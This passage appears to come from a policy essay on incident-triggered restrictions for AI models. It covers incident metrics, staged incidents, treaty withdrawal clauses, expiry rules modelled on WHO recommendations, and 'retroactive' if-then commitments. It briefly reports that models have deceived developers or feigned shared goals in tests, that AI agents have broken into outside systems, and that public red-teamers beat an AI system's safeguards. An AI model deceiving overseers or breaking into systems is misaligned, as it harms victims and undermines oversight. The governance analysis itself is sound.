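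Officials would also have to choose between measuring incidents per agent and measuring total incidents. If the number of agents quadruples and the number of break-ins doubles, each agent is half as likely to cause one, but twice as many companies get hacked. The rate is better for judging whether a model has become more dangerous, and the total for judging whether society needs more protection.

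### How do the restrictions end?

Finke considers a long period without incidents to be weak evidence that it is safe to lift an international agreement's limit on the computing used to train AI. He assumes that people could still use systems as powerful as today's under the limit, so incidents would remain possible and their absence would be some evidence of safety. But the systems built after the limit is lifted would be more powerful than those that had caused no incidents.

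People can also stage incidents. A company that benefits from a rival's suspension could secretly cause another break-in with the rival's model, and a country that had fallen behind could do the same to keep an agreement in place. Ignoring all deliberately caused incidents would exclude deliberate misuse, which is one of the main dangers. In the database that Finke cites, 211 of the 370 incidents in 2025, or 57%, involved malicious actors. An investigator would therefore have to work out who caused each incident and whether they wanted the damage or the extended restriction. Companies that want a limit lifted, by contrast, have an incentive to hide real incidents.

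Finke rates the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy and high for verifiability. The verifiability rating seems too high. If a victim has evidence of an incident, everyone can verify that it happened, but verifying that there were none requires confidence that someone was monitoring everywhere one could occur.

He gives his highest rating for accuracy to progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and a society better able to withstand AI's effects. Such progress is harder to verify. In one of his examples, researchers paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output, and in about 3,000 hours no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a regulator who had lifted a restriction because of the paid test would have been wrong to do it.

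The fixed period in his recommended agreement would be five years. The conditions that the new organisation proposes would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country that wanted the limits gone could therefore end the agreement by refusing every proposal and then refusing the extension.

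A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. This clause is an incident trigger for leaving, and the country that wants to leave decides whether such an event has happened. North Korea used a similar clause to withdraw from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

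A national suspension could follow a simpler arrangement in the health regulations. The WHO's temporary recommendations during an emergency expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, and they cannot continue past the second annual meeting of its members after the emergency began. The official who wants to continue them has to act, so nobody has to prove that the danger has passed. An AI restriction with an expiry date would also need a source of new evidence, because a suspended model causes few incidents and the regulator might otherwise have no grounds for an extension. A public test of the model's safeguards before each expiry would provide some evidence. An incident would then trigger the restriction, and the test results would help the regulator decide when to end it.

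### Should the response be decided in advance?

The main argument for deciding beforehand is that people make worse decisions once they know who will lose money. Before an incident, legislators can ask what they would want to happen if any company's model broke into a hospital. Afterwards, they are dealing with a particular company, its customers and its lobbyists. Madhav and colleagues similarly argue that fixed triggers allow a quick response to epidemics and offer some protection from political pressure. They don't think every decision needs a fixed trigger. Early in an outbreak, when data are scarce, they suggest simple yes-or-no triggers, such as whether a virus is spreading steadily between people. The AI equivalent might be whether a model has broken into an outside system without permission.

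Some people who favour a pause argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments. They say a careful developer in 2020 might have promised to stop development if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things in tests, or come close, and development has continued. On this view, companies should act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

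The argument is a useful check on shifting standards. If behaviour that would have alarmed everyone in 2020 seems normal now, either people have learned that it is less dangerous than they thought, or they have got used to it. A company that continues despite such behaviour should be able to say which explanation applies and give its evidence.

It is seriously flawed as a rule for action, though, because people choosing imaginary promises today know what models have done since and can pick only the lines that models crossed. Researchers might also never agree on the safeguards, and the pause would then never end. A real promise from 2020 would at least have had a fixed text, though developers could have argued about whether a model that lied in an artificial test had met its condition.

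Even a genuine commitment can be tied to the wrong trigger. In 2019 OpenAI was worried that GPT-2 would be used to write fake news, and a law written then might have restricted any model that could write a convincing article. Such a law would have blocked a great deal of harmless software and missed agents that break into companies. The World Bank set the payout conditions for its pandemic bonds with the WHO's help, using data on past outbreaks, and they still worked poorly for later outbreaks.

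Legislators can reduce this risk by testing a proposed trigger on past cases, including ones that led to nothing. They can also attach a mild consequence to a threshold set years in advance. If a model crossed it, the law could require the developer to publish its evidence that the model is safe, and give a regulator a month to restrict the model or explain publicly why not. A badly placed threshold would then waste some time but wouldn't take a useful product away from people.

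Someone also needs the power to change the thresholds as knowledge improves. A company or an official could use that power to loosen a well-chosen threshold just as a valuable model approaches it. One protection is to delay any loosening by six months but let any tightening take effect at once. The developer of a model close to the threshold would then have to meet the old standard or delay the release.
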